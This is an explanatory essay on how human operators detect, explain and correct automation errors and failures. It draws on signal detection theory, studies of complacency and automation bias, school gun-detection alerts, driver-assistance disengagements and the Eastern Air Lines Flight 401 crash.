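# Automation errors and automation failures: what each asks of the human operator

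## What automation leaves for people to do

Automation is any machine or program that does work a person would otherwise do, such as an autopilot or a program that reads X-rays. It can let down the person who depends on it in two ways, through errors and through failures. A car's satellite navigation aid can do both. It makes an error if its map still includes a dirt road that the authorities closed years ago, and it sends the driver down that road until it runs out in the desert. It fails if it loses power and its screen goes blank.

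In *Understanding human management of automation errors*, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013) distinguish automation errors from automation failures. An automation error is an output or action by working automation that does not match the true state of the world. An automation failure occurs when automation is non-responsive, unavailable or disengaged while its user expects it to function. In everyday speech, people call both failures, as when they say their GPS "failed" because it sent them the wrong way. Some researchers also use "automation failure" more broadly, to include software bugs or equipment that works as its designer intended but not as its user expected.

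A bad GPS route can be dangerous. *The GPS* (KUNC, 2011) reports that in July 2010 Donna Cooper, of Pahrump, Nevada, and her family followed their GPS on a day trip to Death Valley and were lost for three days. Dozens of abandoned dirt roads cross the valley, where summer temperatures reach 120 degrees Fahrenheit (about 49 Celsius). McBride and colleagues also use a navigation example from Death Valley. A blank screen could have stranded a family there too if they had no paper map, but they would have known they had no guidance and might have turned back sooner.

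### The four stages

How a breakdown affects a person depends on how much of the work the machine had taken over. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can take over any of four stages, listed here in roughly the order a person handles a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A navigation aid gathers information when it picks up satellite signals, analyses it when it works out where the car is on the map, and chooses an action when it selects a route. The driver then carries out the action by turning the wheel, unless the car steers itself.

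Automation can do more or less of the work within each stage. At the third stage, one program might list possible actions, another might recommend a single action, and another might carry out its choice unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. The stages also constrain each other. A system that makes decisions entirely without the operator must also carry them out, or they would be only recommendations. The link between analysis and choice is looser, since a physician can enter her own diagnosis and have the program recommend only the treatment.

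The definition of an automation error as output that "does not match the true state of the world" fits some stages better than others. At the first two stages there is usually a fact to compare the output with. The car is on a given road or it isn't, and a tumour is present or absent, even if nobody can be sure at the time. Choosing an action also involves weighing harms. If a program recommends surgery on an uncertain diagnosis, its recommendation depends on how it weighs the harm of a needless operation against the harm of an untreated disease, and the physician may weigh those harms differently. The physician could then reject the recommendation without disputing any of the program's facts about the patient, and it would be odd to call that an automation error. The closed road is a clear case because the aid chose its route using a false map. There is a related argument over whether a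 miss counts as an error when designers knowingly set a warning system to let some dangerous events pass.

### The operator as supervisor

Automation that takes over several stages gives the person a different job. Olson, who reviewed research on the drawbacks of cockpit automation with US Air Force transport aircraft in mind, treats the automated cockpit as a supervisory control system, in which the pilot works with the automation rather than being replaced by it. The pilot instructs the automation, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Each duty brings its own opportunities for mistakes. A pilot can enter the wrong instruction, lose track of the autopilot's mode, or step in too late.

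Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the same job more gloomily in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She started from a remark by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. She pointed out that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable will try to replace the operator with automation, but the operator must still do whatever "the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are left over rather than chosen to suit people's abilities, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who must do them. The operator's two main duties are to check that the automatic system is working correctly and to take over when it is not, often with manual skills that have faded from disuse.

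Bainbridge also held that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, so trying to remove human error from a system introduces more of it through the designers. She admitted that evidence was hard to get. People who had collected figures on designer error were reluctant to publish them, because some types of error are reported more readily than others and people can disagree about where an error came from. The point about leftover tasks doesn't depend on such figures, because it follows from how designers divide the work. It applies to both kinds of breakdown. The designer of the navigation aid left people to notice when a road no longer exists and to find their way when the screen is dead.

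### Error management

Error management is the operator's work of detecting, explaining and correcting a breakdown. The term is slightly misleading because it covers automation failures as well as automation errors.

For the driver on the closed road, detecting means noticing that something is wrong, which is hard because plenty of good desert roads are also rough and empty. Explaining means working out why. The map may be old, or the driver may have typed in the wrong destination or missed a turn some miles back, and the remedy differs in each case. Correcting means acting on the problem, for instance by turning round while there is still fuel. With the blank screen, one glance is enough to detect the breakdown. The explanation may be a loose cable, and if plugging it back in doesn't help, the driver can leave further diagnosis until the end of the trip. Most of the effort goes into correcting,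 because the driver now has to navigate unaided.

Automation failures are not always easy to detect. A breakdown of either kind can be announced, meaning that the system alerts the operator, or silent. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) includes cases in which airliner crews did not notice that part of the automation had disengaged.

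The three-part division is older than the review by McBride and colleagues. According to MITRE, a US research organisation that has surveyed the work on failure detection, Curry and Gai divided the response to a system failure into detection, identification and corrective action in 1976. In their account, operators can make mistakes at any of the three stages when their mental model of the system, built up through training and experience, doesn't match reality. Missing or inaccurate information also causes mistakes, and stress from a heavy workload makes matters worse. The driver in the desert has a faulty mental model, in which the aid's map is reliable, and lacks information, because the screen doesn't show how old the map is.

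Airlines use the phrase "error management" slightly differently, to mean managing the crew's own errors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published a study of it based on interviews with 14 experienced instructors, check captains and training captains. It has three stages: avoidance, detection and response. Avoidance mostly doesn't apply when the error is the automation's, though the operator can still catch the error. A driver can't prevent a mistake in a map that somebody else compiled, whereas a pilot can plan ahead to avoid misreading a chart.

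### What gets in the way

Catching it depends first on situation awareness, knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A driver with good situation awareness on the closed road sees that the tyre tracks have stopped, realises that nobody comes this way any more, and foresees that the car may get stuck with no one to help. A driver who has only been following the arrow on the screen may miss all of this.

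There is evidence that automation reduces situation awareness even when it works properly. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a study in which drivers using automation travelled further before reacting to hazards than drivers without it. This held both for hazards they could anticipate, such as another car indicating, and for surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. George Nasser, the lead author, said drivers pay less attention to what the automation is doing once they no longer have control and have come to trust the vehicle. The study tested hazards on the road, not breakdowns of the automation, so it is only indirect evidence about error management. But drivers who are slow to notice a pedestrian will probably also be slow to notice that the car has misjudged one.

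Complacency is checking automation too little because it has usually worked. For example, a driver whose navigation aid has been right on two hundred trips stops reading the road signs. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from American pilots and controllers, has a harsher definition: self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, 2021). It is hard to judge when that assumption is unjustified, because nobody can check everything and it is reasonable to check less often after two hundred good trips. Calling an operator complacent after an accident is much easier than saying beforehand how much checking would be enough.

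Research on attention suggests that complacency often arises because busy operators take attention away from the task that seems to need it least, which makes it look less like a character flaw. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not cure it.

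Automation bias is following automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on bad advice, as when the driver turns onto the closed road although it is plainly a disused track. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alert. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias, too, occurred in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

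Definitions of automation bias vary, which affects who is judged to have it. Macnamara (2026), writing about large language models, describes it as favouring information from an automated system over information from a human expert, even when the automated information is less accurate. That would exclude the driver in the desert, because no human expert was involved. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines it much more broadly as a person's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, which would include most complacency as well. The definition based on the search for evidence falls between these two in breadth and identifies what the person failed to do.

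In a 2025 experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid called Caskade recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right, and on eight trials it recommended the worse one. Participants followed the bad advice 56.6 percent of the time and good advice 75.3 percent of the time, so they were not following the aid blindly. A first experiment had found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The 56.6 percent figure alone does not show how much the aid biased people, because someone who ignored it and chose at random would have matched its bad advice half the time. Measuring the bias would require knowing how well these participants would have chosen without the aid. One group used a version designed to be more transparent and followed the bad advice on 60.6 percent of trials, compared with 51.3 percent for the control group. That difference could easily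 be chance, so there is no sign that transparency protected them.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. But the two do not apply equally to automation errors and automation failures. Complacency can hide a silent failure as readily as a silent error, since in either case nobody is looking. An operator makes an error of commission by following the automation's advice, so a failure that leaves the screen blank cannot cause one. Errors of omission can come from either kind of breakdown, because the operator hears nothing whether an alarm has lost power or is working but misses the danger.

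### The review and its framework

McBride, Rogers and Fisk, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, brought these separate lines of research together in a review published online in August 2013 and in print in 2014. The National Institute on Aging and the tractor manufacturer Deere & Company supported the work, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond cockpits. The review examined which variables contribute to error management when people work with automation, a process McBride and colleagues thought researchers did not yet understand well.

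They answered with a systematic review, in which reviewers search the literature by a stated procedure instead of collecting the papers they happen to know. They selected work from two fields: human–automation interaction, which covers how people use and monitor machines, and human error, which covers how people make and catch mistakes, often with no automation involved. The authors identified four groups of variables in this work. Three relate to the automation, the person, and the task, and they call the fourth emergent.

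Findings from other research suggest which variables each group could include. An aid's transparency would be a variable of the automation, expertise a variable of the person, and the number of other jobs competing for attention a variable of the task. An emergent variable arises only when a particular person uses particular automation for a particular task. Situation awareness fits that description because the same driver may have plenty of it in an ordinary car and much less after an hour in one that steers itself.

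McBride and colleagues built these groups into a framework for managing automation errors, which extends earlier models, and identified variables that designers and trainers could improve. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent automation bias, but it may still help with the later parts of the work. A trained pilot may be no quicker to doubt the autopilot but better at working out what it has done and at flying the aircraft by hand.

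The review covered both automation failures and automation errors because people have to manage both. If a car's navigation system has a wrong map or a dead screen, someone in the car has to notice, work out what has happened and find another way home. That is a good reason to put both in one framework, but it does not show that the same remedies will work for both. For example, a loud tone when an autopilot disconnects helps a crew with an automation failure, but not with an error in which the autopilot stays engaged and flies them accurately towards the wrong place.

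## Automation errors: output that does not match the world

An autopilot that flies accurately towards the wrong place is still working, but its output is wrong. Output here includes signals, diagnoses, recommendations and control movements. It also includes silence, if people rely on the automation to signal trouble. If a kitchen is burning and a working smoke detector stays quiet, its silence is an automation error, because the household takes it to mean that there is no fire.

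### Misses, false alarms, misdiagnoses and wrong actions

A miss occurs when automation does not signal a condition that is present. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and then himself. The school had Omnilert software that searches security-camera images for guns, but it raised no alarm. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that district officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. A wounded student later sued the company. *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, from WPLN News, quotes Omnilert's statement that its system "did not malfunction in any way". The company said the school ran the software on about a quarter of its cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria faced a different part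 of the room. The software later detected police officers' drawn guns through that same camera.

A false alarm signals a condition that is absent. In October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a student holding an empty bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as carrying a gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched him, as Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The company expressed regret but said that "the process functioned as intended". According to a timeline in the Baltimore Banner, the district's safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert to a school police officer. Police arrived 19 minutes after the software sent the alert. The handcuffing therefore resulted from both an automation error, the false alert, and a human mistake.

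In a misdiagnosis, the automation responds to something real but misidentifies it. Software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients who do not have it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted these misdiagnoses in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to steady the heart's rhythm and prevent clots. A misdiagnosis can be both a false alarm and a miss, because the software reports a condition the patient doesn't have and may overlook the one the patient does have.

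Automation often takes a wrong action because it has misread the situation. COACH is a system that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. If a person only touched the taps, COACH might register the water as running and give a prompt for the wrong step, or none at all. In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, a 2008 trial with six participants, the researchers counted errors in 170 of 750 observed conditions, or 23 percent. They classed all of the errors as misses or false alarms, although a person at the sink would experience some of them as bad instructions.

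### Signal detection theory

Misses and false alarms both arise because evidence is usually ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In its invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A clinic that must answer yes or no has to pick a cut-off, say 30, and treat every reading at or above it as a sign of disease. However carefully the clinic measures, some healthy eyes will read above the cut-off (false alarms) and some diseased eyes below it (misses).

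Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists then adopted, describes a detector by two properties. Sensitivity is how well the detector can tell whether a condition is present. The threshold is the amount of evidence it needs before it signals. Better sensors or algorithms can raise sensitivity. Moving the threshold changes the mix of misses and false alarms but not the sensitivity.

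A detector's hit rate is the share of real cases that it signals, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it signals. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and it lies higher for a more sensitive detector.

A common measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence in the two groups of cases, in units of standard deviation. If the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, then

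d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, according to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, 0 means performance at chance and 5 would be nearly perfect.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 pumps, 10 of which are faulty. Its designer can set a lax threshold or a strict one.

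| | Lax threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| d′ | 2.93 | 2.91 |
| Faults detected | 9 | 6 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 4 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 15% | about 60% |

With the lax threshold, the monitor detects 9 of the 10 faults but also gives false alarms for 5 percent of the 990 sound pumps, or about 50. Only 9 of its about 59 alarms are true. With the strict threshold, it gives about 10 alarms, 6 of them true, but misses 4 faults. The values of d′ are almost equal, so these could be two settings of the same monitor.

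A monitor with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent can still be wrong in most of its alarms if the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present, is low. Sound pumps outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so 5 percent of the sound pumps is more than 90 percent of the faulty ones. Schuler works through a detector with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 on 100 cases, 40 of them real. It gives 32 true alarms and 24 false ones, so 57 percent are true. On the 1,000 pumps, the same detector would give 8 true alarms and 396 false ones, so 2 percent would be true. Experimenters usually make hazards much more common than they are in real life, so the share of true alarms in a laboratory is a poor guide to the share in a factory.

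Guns in schools are rarer than faulty pumps. Baltimore County's software searches pictures from 9,500 cameras for guns and has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023. Fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police, according to a state inspector general's report covered by The Baltimore Banner. This figure only approximates the share of true alarms, because an alert about a police officer's gun is correct but needs no call. Still, one would expect that share to be very low, given how rare guns in schools are.

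Counting correct answers is a bad way to choose a threshold, because a monitor that never signalled would classify 990 of the 1,000 pumps correctly. The strict monitor classifies 992 correctly and the lax one 950.

The choice depends on what each error costs. Moving from the strict threshold to the lax one catches 3 more faults and adds about 46 false alarms, or about 15 for each extra fault. That is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than about 15 times as much as a needless inspection. Swets and colleagues describe a formula for the best of all possible thresholds, which takes account of base rates, costs and benefits. It treats the threshold as a likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the evidence at the cut-off is to come from a faulty pump than from a sound one. If we ignore any separate benefit from correct answers, the best ratio is

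(sound cases ÷ faulty cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The first term is 99 for the pumps. Assuming equal bell curves again, the lax threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, so it is best if a miss is about 58 times as bad as a false alarm. The strict threshold has a ratio of about 33, so it is best if a miss is only three times as bad.

Wickens and Colcombe observed in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that designers tend to set alarm thresholds low because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate, though, because operators who hear many of them may begin to ignore true alarms too.

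### Is an expected miss an error?

Suppose the designer chooses the strict threshold, states in the manual that the monitor will miss about four faults in ten, and sells it to a factory. A pump then breaks down without warning. There is an argument that the monitor made no error:

1. The evidence from faulty pumps overlaps with the evidence from sound ones, so no useful threshold will catch every fault without many false alarms.
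2. The designer therefore had to accept some misses, and knowingly accepted about four in ten.
3. The evidence from this pump fell below the threshold, and the monitor stayed silent, as its program required.
4. A machine makes an error only when it departs from what its designer programmed it to do.
5. So the monitor's silence was not an error.

The argument depends on its fourth premise, since the first three are true of many warning systems and the conclusion follows from the four. McBride and colleagues consider the objection that designers expect misses. They reply that output is judged against the true state of the world. The pump was faulty and the monitor gave no sign of it, whatever the designer expected.

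This reply seems right, at least when the subject is what operators have to manage. The factory worker has the same work to do whether or not the designer expected the miss. The fourth premise also rules out too many errors. The designer of the lax monitor expects about 50 false alarms, so none of them would count as errors, and a monitor programmed never to signal could not make any. The designer also expected four misses in ten, not a miss on this particular pump, and expecting a rate of misses does not stop each miss from being an error.

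The objection has a point about repair and blame. A technician who tested the monitor would find nothing to fix, and the factory bought it knowing its limits. The fourth premise fairly describes a malfunction, and some engineering definitions of error come close to it. So Omnilert could be correct that its software did not malfunction at Antioch and that the process at Kenwood ran as intended, but that would not show that either output matched the world.

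Software can make an error by following its specification. Some hospital software alerts physicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, by applying a published set of criteria. Those criteria are so broad that they lead to overdiagnosis even when people apply them, and automating them increases the number of false positives, according to *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma*. A physician who believes a false alert may give the patient extra fluid or withhold a drug the patient needs. The alert is an automation error because it does not match the patient's condition, even though the software applied the criteria correctly.

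But we can compare an output with the world only after deciding what the output is about. The silence at Antioch was wrong if it meant "there is no gun in the cafeteria", but on Omnilert's account it matched the world if it meant only "there is no gun in this camera's picture". Omnilert defends the narrower reading by saying that a person watching the same camera could not have seen the gun either.

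Collision warnings in cars raise the same difficulty. Kass explains in *Unnecessary alarms* that a conventional system calculates the time to collision from physical measurements, while drivers also consider what they and other road users intend to do. Suppose an alarm sounds as a driver closes on a car that is about to turn off the road. The alarm is true if it means that the cars will collide if they keep their present speeds, but false if it means that they are going to collide. Kass calls such alarms "unnecessary", a term that avoids choosing between the two meanings.

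The specification therefore has some bearing on whether an output is an error, because it helps determine what a signal means. The fairest reading of a signal is probably the one a user could reasonably adopt given what they had been told. Omnilert says the district decided which cameras would run the software, so the district's security staff had reason to read the absence of an alert narrowly. A parent who had heard only that the school had gun detection would have read it broadly and would call the Antioch case a miss.

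### Forecasts

If a program gives a 70 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, it would be harsh to call the forecast an error, because it allowed for a dry day. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. Suppose the program gives a 70 percent chance on a hundred days. If it rains on about 70 of them, its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it predicts. If it rains on only 40, the program is wrong about the world, although nobody can pick out the day on which it made the error. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A program that gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning could be perfectly calibrated but would have no sensitivity.

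A forecast given as a probability can count as an error once someone turns it into a yes or a no. Swets and colleagues point out that a probability must be converted into a decision, usually with a threshold. If a sports ground has an alarm that sounds whenever the chance of rain exceeds 60 percent, an alarm on a dry day is a false alarm. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that errors are unavoidable when automation predicts an uncertain future. That is a good reason not to blame the alarm's designer, but the groundskeeper has still covered the pitch unnecessarily.

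Omnilert describes its alerts as possible threats for a person to review, which makes them rather like forecasts. On that reading, finding a bag of crisps does not prove an alert wrong, just as one dry day does not refute a 70 percent chance of rain. The alerts can still be criticised as a group, because if fewer than one in a hundred requires the police, staff who take "possible" to mean "fairly likely" will be badly misled.

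### Recommendations and values

Suppose the physician in the earlier case, who weighs harms differently from the program, agrees with its estimate that a patient has a 10 percent chance of cancer. The program recommends a biopsy whenever the chance is above 5 percent, which makes sense if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. The physician would wait until the chance reached 20 percent, which makes sense if missing a cancer is only 4 times as bad.

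The definition of an automation error does not settle whether the program made an error here, because examining the patient's tissue cannot show whether a missed cancer is 4 or 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A clear biopsy would not prove the physician right either, since the physician and the program both put the chance of that result at 90 percent.

One could object that the weights should reflect what this patient wants, which is a fact about the world. Some patients dread an operation more than a small risk of cancer, and others feel the opposite. If the program is meant to serve the patient's preferences and its designers assumed the wrong ones, its recommendation does fail to match part of the world and can fairly be called an error. The physician's weights could be wrong in the same way.

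A hospital that counted every rejected recommendation as an automation error would overstate how often the program was wrong. The physician may also come to trust the program less than its diagnoses justify. The Caskade experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had decided beforehand which manoeuvre was better.

### Right answers from bad data

A loose electrode can distort an electrocardiogram so that the software reads it as atrial fibrillation. If the patient happens to have atrial fibrillation, the output matches the world, so by definition there is no automation error. This definition seems too generous, because the next patient with a loose electrode may get the same diagnosis and have a healthy heart.

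*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes process and outcome as loosely coupled. A bad process can lead to a good outcome, and vice versa, and hindsight biases people's judgement of the process. It is better to keep the definition and say that the software's process was faulty on this occasion. The physician has no diagnosis to correct, but somebody should still fix the electrode. Nobody is likely to look for the fault, because the diagnosis would prove correct when checked.

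Bad data can also come from the operator, and McBride and colleagues exclude these cases from automation errors. If a pilot enters too low a weight for the aircraft, the computer may return a take-off speed that is too slow. That would be an automation error if the only test were whether the output matched the world. The exclusion adds a second test based on the source of the mistake. This is sensible, since otherwise every typing slip would count as an automation error. A bad reading from the automation's own sensor still counts, because the sensor is part of the automation.

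### Truths that nobody can know in time

Operators sometimes learn too late whether the output was correct, or never find out. Swets and colleagues discuss how investigators establish the truth when they test a diagnostic system. For cancer, the best standard is tissue analysis after surgery or autopsy, but this is mostly available for patients who seemed to have the disease. For the others, investigators often have to rely on years without symptoms as evidence that the patient did not have cancer. In lie detection, court verdicts may be wrong and even confessions may be false. Investigators must also establish the truth without using the system they are testing. If they use magnetic resonance scans to help decide which patients have cancer, and then test the scans against those decisions, they are partly comparing the scans with themselves.

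The definition is still correct, because a miss is an error even before anyone discovers it. But the radiologist cannot use the definition to decide whether to doubt the software, because she must decide before the truth is known. She has only the scan, the patient's history and what she knows of the software's record.

A wrong prediction is even harder to detect when acting on it prevents anyone from testing it. A driver who brakes at a collision alarm may never learn whether the cars would have collided. If a program predicts that a psychiatric patient will become violent after discharge and the hospital keeps the patient in, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. A hospital that acted on every such prediction would never find out how many were false alarms.

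## Automation failures: no output when it is expected

A radiologist who doubts her software's diagnosis can check it against the scan, but if the program crashes, she has to read the scan without its help. An automation failure like this leaves no output to compare with the world, so the relevant questions are whether the automation was running and whether its user expected it to be.

### The forms of failure

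The most obvious failure is a loss of power or a broken part, as when a navigation aid's screen goes blank. A frozen system still has power but no longer responds. It can be harder to spot than a dead one because the screen may keep showing the last image.

Automation can also switch itself off. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers described the systems disengaging in bad weather, in curves, on roads with missing lane markings, and when the system classified the driver as inattentive or speeding. Sometimes they could find no reason. One driver's car began beeping and prompted the driver to take control, then worked normally when the driver re-engaged the system at the next corner. Another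 driver, alone on a motorway at night, saw a red steering wheel appear on the display with an instruction to take over immediately. A third reported that Autopilot's software had crashed. The researchers recruited drivers through online forums and social media, so the interviews do not show how often these disengagements happen.

Sheridan and Nadler's *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* describes an accident in which the autopilot of a Simmons Airlines ATR-72, a twin-propeller airliner, disengaged itself because of icing.

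An operator can disconnect automation by accident. Some of the Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off by turning the steering wheel a little too hard while supervising. Too light a grip could also switch it off, because the car treated a light grip as inattention. One driver described losing Autopilot despite resting a hand on the wheel. In that case, an automation error (wrongly detecting inattention) led to an automation failure (Autopilot switching off).

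In a partial loss, one function stops while the others continue. An autopilot might keep turning an aircraft to the correct headings after it has stopped holding altitude.

Finally, the operator may never have switched the function on. In 2007 the captain of Kenya Airways Flight 507 called for the autopilot after a night take-off from Douala, Cameroon. The autopilot had no fault, but neither pilot engaged it. The aircraft rolled slowly to the right with nobody steering, the pilots lost control, and all 114 people on board died.

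### Whose expectation counts

People often switch automation off on purpose. The Tesla drivers did so because they were tired, in a hurry or enjoying the road, because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other drivers, or because they thought the car was about to make a mistake. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a later companion to *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, cites several studies in which drivers disengaged as a precaution. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, since nobody can tell what the car would have done. These disengagements are not automation failures, because a driver who has just switched the system off does not expect it to steer.

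But two people can expect different things from the same automation. If one pilot switches off the autopilot without telling the other, the second pilot still expects it to fly the aircraft. The autopilot has then failed, under this definition, for the second pilot but not for the first. This is awkward, but it fits the work each has to do, since only the second pilot has to detect that the autopilot is off.

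It seems right to count a missing output as a failure only when the automation has the function and its user could reasonably think it was running. A driver who expects ordinary cruise control to steer round a bend is badly mistaken, but the automation has not failed, because it has no steering function.

McBride and colleagues' two definitions treat operator mistakes inconsistently. Wrong output does not count as an automation error if the operator entered bad data, but an autopilot that a pilot disconnects by accident does count as an automation failure. The difference can be defended on practical grounds, because a pilot who types in a weight knows that the computer will use it and can check the figure, whereas a pilot who leans on the controls may not know that they have given any instruction. I don't find this defence very convincing, since people also overlook their typing slips.

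A protective shutdown is harder to classify. Suppose a car's steering system switches itself off in heavy rain because its cameras can no longer detect the lane markings, and the manual includes a warning about this. One could argue that this is not a failure, because the system did what its designers intended and continuing to steer would have been worse.

But a fuse that blows as designed still puts the lights out. In the same way, the car's steering function stopped even though its protective function worked. A driver who was relying on the steering has the same work to do as if a cable had broken, whatever the designers intended. For the same reason, a miss that designers expected still counts as an automation error. McBride and colleagues take a similarly broad view, and use a medical infusion controller that turns itself off as an example.

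A protective shutdown is an automation failure if the operator still expects the function when it stops. If the car issues a takeover request and keeps steering until the driver has control, the event is a handover, because the driver no longer expects the car to steer when it stops. The same shutdown could be a handover for an alert driver and a failure for one who missed the request. Whether a shutdown is a failure is a separate question from whether designers should include it.

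### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 crashed in the Everglades, west of Miami, while its crew tried to find out why a light had not come on. The aircraft had entered service four months earlier and carried a new type of recorder. This allowed the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to time many of the events to the second in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

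The flight from New York was uneventful until the crew lowered the landing gear. A green light should have shown that the nose gear was down and locked, but it stayed dark. The captain raised and lowered the gear again, with the same result. At 23:34 the crew told the tower they would have to circle, and they climbed to 2,000 feet. Two minutes later the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot.

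The dark light could mean that the gear was not locked, or only that the light had failed. The first officer removed its lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain told the second officer to go down to the electronics bay below the cockpit and look through an optical sight at two rods that line up when the gear is locked.

At about this time the autopilot probably stopped holding the altitude. In its basic mode, control wheel steering, the L-1011's autopilot kept the aircraft's attitude (the angle of its nose and wings) steady, and a pilot could change the attitude with light pressure on the controls. In its command modes it followed a selected heading or path. The crew could add altitude hold to either type of mode. If a pilot pushed or pulled the control column hard enough, altitude hold disengaged and the autopilot only kept the nose at a steady angle.

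Releasing altitude hold took 15 pounds of force with one of the aircraft's two pitch computers and 20 pounds with the other. Releasing it did not move the autopilot's engagement lever or set off a disconnect warning, and the autopilot could still steer to a selected heading. Normally, the only signs were that a light went out on the panel below the windscreen and an altitude indication disappeared from each pilot's display. Because the two computers differed, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds could have left the first officer's indication on after the captain's had gone out. The NTSB believed the crew were using the 20-pound computer, in which case both indications would have gone out.

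At 23:37:24, 288 seconds before the crash, the recorder registered a slight downward movement and the aircraft sank 100 feet. A nose-up input stopped this descent after about 30 seconds. The NTSB suggested that the captain might have pressed on the control column as he turned to speak to the second officer. Later accounts are more definite. A table of accidents compiled by MITRE presents the light force on the control wheel as fact, and the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011, Eastern Airlines Flight 401, N310EA* attributes the crash to an inadvertent autopilot disconnection.

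Without altitude hold, a change in engine power could make the aircraft climb or sink unless a pilot raised or lowered the nose. One or both pilots pulled back the throttles, perhaps because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. These power reductions, together with slight movements of the controls, started a descent that nobody noticed. The autopilot still kept the aircraft heading west.

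The captain and first officer discussed the lens assembly from 23:38:56 to 23:41:05. At 23:40:38, a half-second warning chime sounded because the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude. Neither pilot mentioned it or corrected the altitude. On other L-1011s an amber light would also have flashed, but Eastern's version suppressed that light below 2,500 feet. Shortly after 23:41 the second officer put his head back into the cockpit and reported that it was too dark to see the rods. An airline maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit went down to help him.

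At 23:41:40 a controller in Miami asked the crew how things were "comin' along out there". The controller had just noticed a reading of 900 feet on the radar display but did not mention it. The equipment sometimes showed false altitudes for up to three sweeps of the radar. The crew asked to return to the airport and began a left turn.

At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Two seconds later he asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet, and the captain exclaimed, "Hey, what's happening here?" The aircraft hit the ground at 23:42:12, 94 seconds after the chime.

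The plane carried 163 passengers and 13 crew members. The NTSB recorded 99 deaths, including 5 crew members. Another two people died of their injuries more than a week later, bringing the full toll to 101, but federal rules required the NTSB to class their injuries as "nonfatal". The FAA's summary gives 112 deaths, but the same page later repeats the NTSB's figures.

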